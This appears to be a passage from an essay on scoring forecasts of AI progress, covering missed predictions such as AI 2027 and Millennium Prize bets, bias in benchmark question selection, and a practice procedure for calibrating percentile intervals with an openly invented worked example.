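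*AI 2027* described a single course of events, so a grade of 65% can't be converted into a percentile or a surprisal. Someone who thought the scenario had a 10% chance of running on schedule shouldn't be surprised that it ran late. Its authors lengthened their timelines during 2025, but in April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shortened the group's timelines slightly further.

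Other people were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's estimate of a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did. His surprisal was only 1.3 bits, because he had given a 40% chance that it wouldn't happen. If he had said 99%, it would have been 6.6 bits. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company's system would prove theorems as well as he could by the end of the year, and it didn't.

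Many forecasts that miss get the direction right but the date wrong. In 2023, the State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its own predictions, forecast that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. The review marked this forecast wrong a year later, and it then came true. The report's editors think a forecast with a date should lose points for being early.

### Whether the questions exaggerate the errors

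The benchmarks in these contests probably make forecasters look more pessimistic than they are. People tend to write forecasting questions about new, hard tests where AI still scores near zero. A forecast of 12.7% on MATH could have been at most 12.7 points too high but up to about 87 points too low.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scores ten forecasts she made in January, five at 80% probability and five at 20%. By 13 August, mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, while video and organising events were roughly on track. No AI had planned a wedding from start to finish. She concludes that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She acknowledges that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify. Tasks that are easy to grade are also easier for AI to learn.

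Her tally alone doesn't show this. If each unmet milestone had a constant monthly chance of being met, her probabilities imply that 3.8 of the ten should have been met by then. She counts two as clearly achieved, one as probably achieved, and one, a publishable mathematics paper, as achieved in spirit. That total is about what calibrated forecasts would produce, so her estimate relies on her judgement of how close AI is to the others. The grading is also uncertain, because she delegated much of it to two AI models, which gave different answers on whether an AI could already organise a child's birthday party.

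Selection can't explain everything. The tournament's experts gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Still, the later survey suggests that forecasters who follow AI closely had mostly stopped underestimating benchmark progress by 2025. Someone who raises their forecasts a lot today because of what happened on MATH in 2022 may overshoot, as many did on SWE-bench Verified.

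### A practice procedure

Waiting a year for each result is a slow way to learn, but old benchmarks provide quick practice:

1. Ask someone else to collect 20 or 30 old record histories and cut each one at a random date.
2. Look only at the scores before the cut. Write down the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the record one year later.
3. Reveal that score and note where it fell, before moving to the next history.
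4. After at least ten rounds, count the results above the 90th percentile, below the 10th and above the 50th.
5. Widen or shift the intervals, then test the change on new histories.

Here are ten invented rounds, with scores in percent.

| Round | 10th | 50th | 90th | Result | Where it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 46 | 52 | 49 | Upper half |
| 2 | 62 | 65 | 70 | 73 | Above the 90th |
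| 3 | 23 | 27 | 34 | 26 | Lower half |
| 4 | 76 | 79 | 83 | 81 | Upper half |
| 5 | 13 | 17 | 25 | 38 | Above the 90th |
| 6 | 56 | 60 | 66 | 58 | Lower half |
| 7 | 35 | 39 | 46 | 44 | Upper half |
| 8 | 69 | 72 | 76 | 78 | Above the 90th |
| 9 | 48 | 52 | 58 | 50 | Lower half |
| 10 | 30 | 34 | 40 | 43 | Above the 90th |

Four results are above the 90th percentile. If the forecaster is calibrated and the histories are independent, the chance of at least four is 1.3%. Seven results are above the median, but under the same assumptions the chance of at least seven is 17%. So the forecaster should raise the 90th percentiles and leave the medians alone for now.

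To decide how far to raise the 90th percentiles, we can divide each result's distance above the median by the distance from the median to the 90th percentile. In round 2 that is 8 / 5, or 1.6. Only round 5 has a higher ratio, at 2.6. If the forecaster had put every 90th percentile 1.7 times as far above the median, only round 5's result would have exceeded it, which is the one in ten we want.

Intervals should be scored on width as well as hits, because an interval from 0% to 100% would never miss. A common score for an 80% interval adds its width to 10 times the distance by which the result fell outside it, and lower is better. In round 5, the interval is 12 points wide and the result is 13 points above it, so the score is 12 + 130 = 142. Over the ten rounds, the original intervals average 31 and the widened ones 21. Widening raises the scores in the six rounds where the original intervals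 were wide enough, but lowers them by much more in the other four. Part of that improvement comes from choosing the factor of 1.7 after seeing the answers, which is why the last step uses new histories.

### How practice goes wrong

The most obvious problem is that you may already know the answers. Anyone who follows AI knows roughly what happened on MMLU after 2020, and will recognise its scores even with the name removed. This also affects real contests, as when one participant in the 2022 tournament skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did. For practice, obscure benchmarks are better than famous ones, and the records of an unfamiliar video game may be better still.

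Hindsight bias is harder to remove, because it doesn't require knowing the particular answer. Someone who practises on curves from 2021 knows that language models were about to improve enormously, and will guess high on all of them. After the first MATH result, one reader argued that forecasters should have put the chance of even an 80% score above 5%, and admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. But the reader had sensible evidence, which the forecasters could have looked up in 2021. The record on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. A forecaster should write down such reasons along with the percentiles. Mixing old curves with a few forecasts of future results also helps, since hindsight can't affect those.

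The choice of curves can bias the intervals in either direction. People remember ImageNet and MATH because their records jumped, so someone who practises on famous benchmarks will learn to expect jumps too often. Cutting each curve just before its biggest rise has the same effect. Someone who practises on popular benchmarks with dozens of small improvements will learn to expect jumps too rarely. Whoever collects the curves should therefore use a fixed rule, such as taking every tenth benchmark with at least five records in an archive, and include those whose record didn't improve after the cut.
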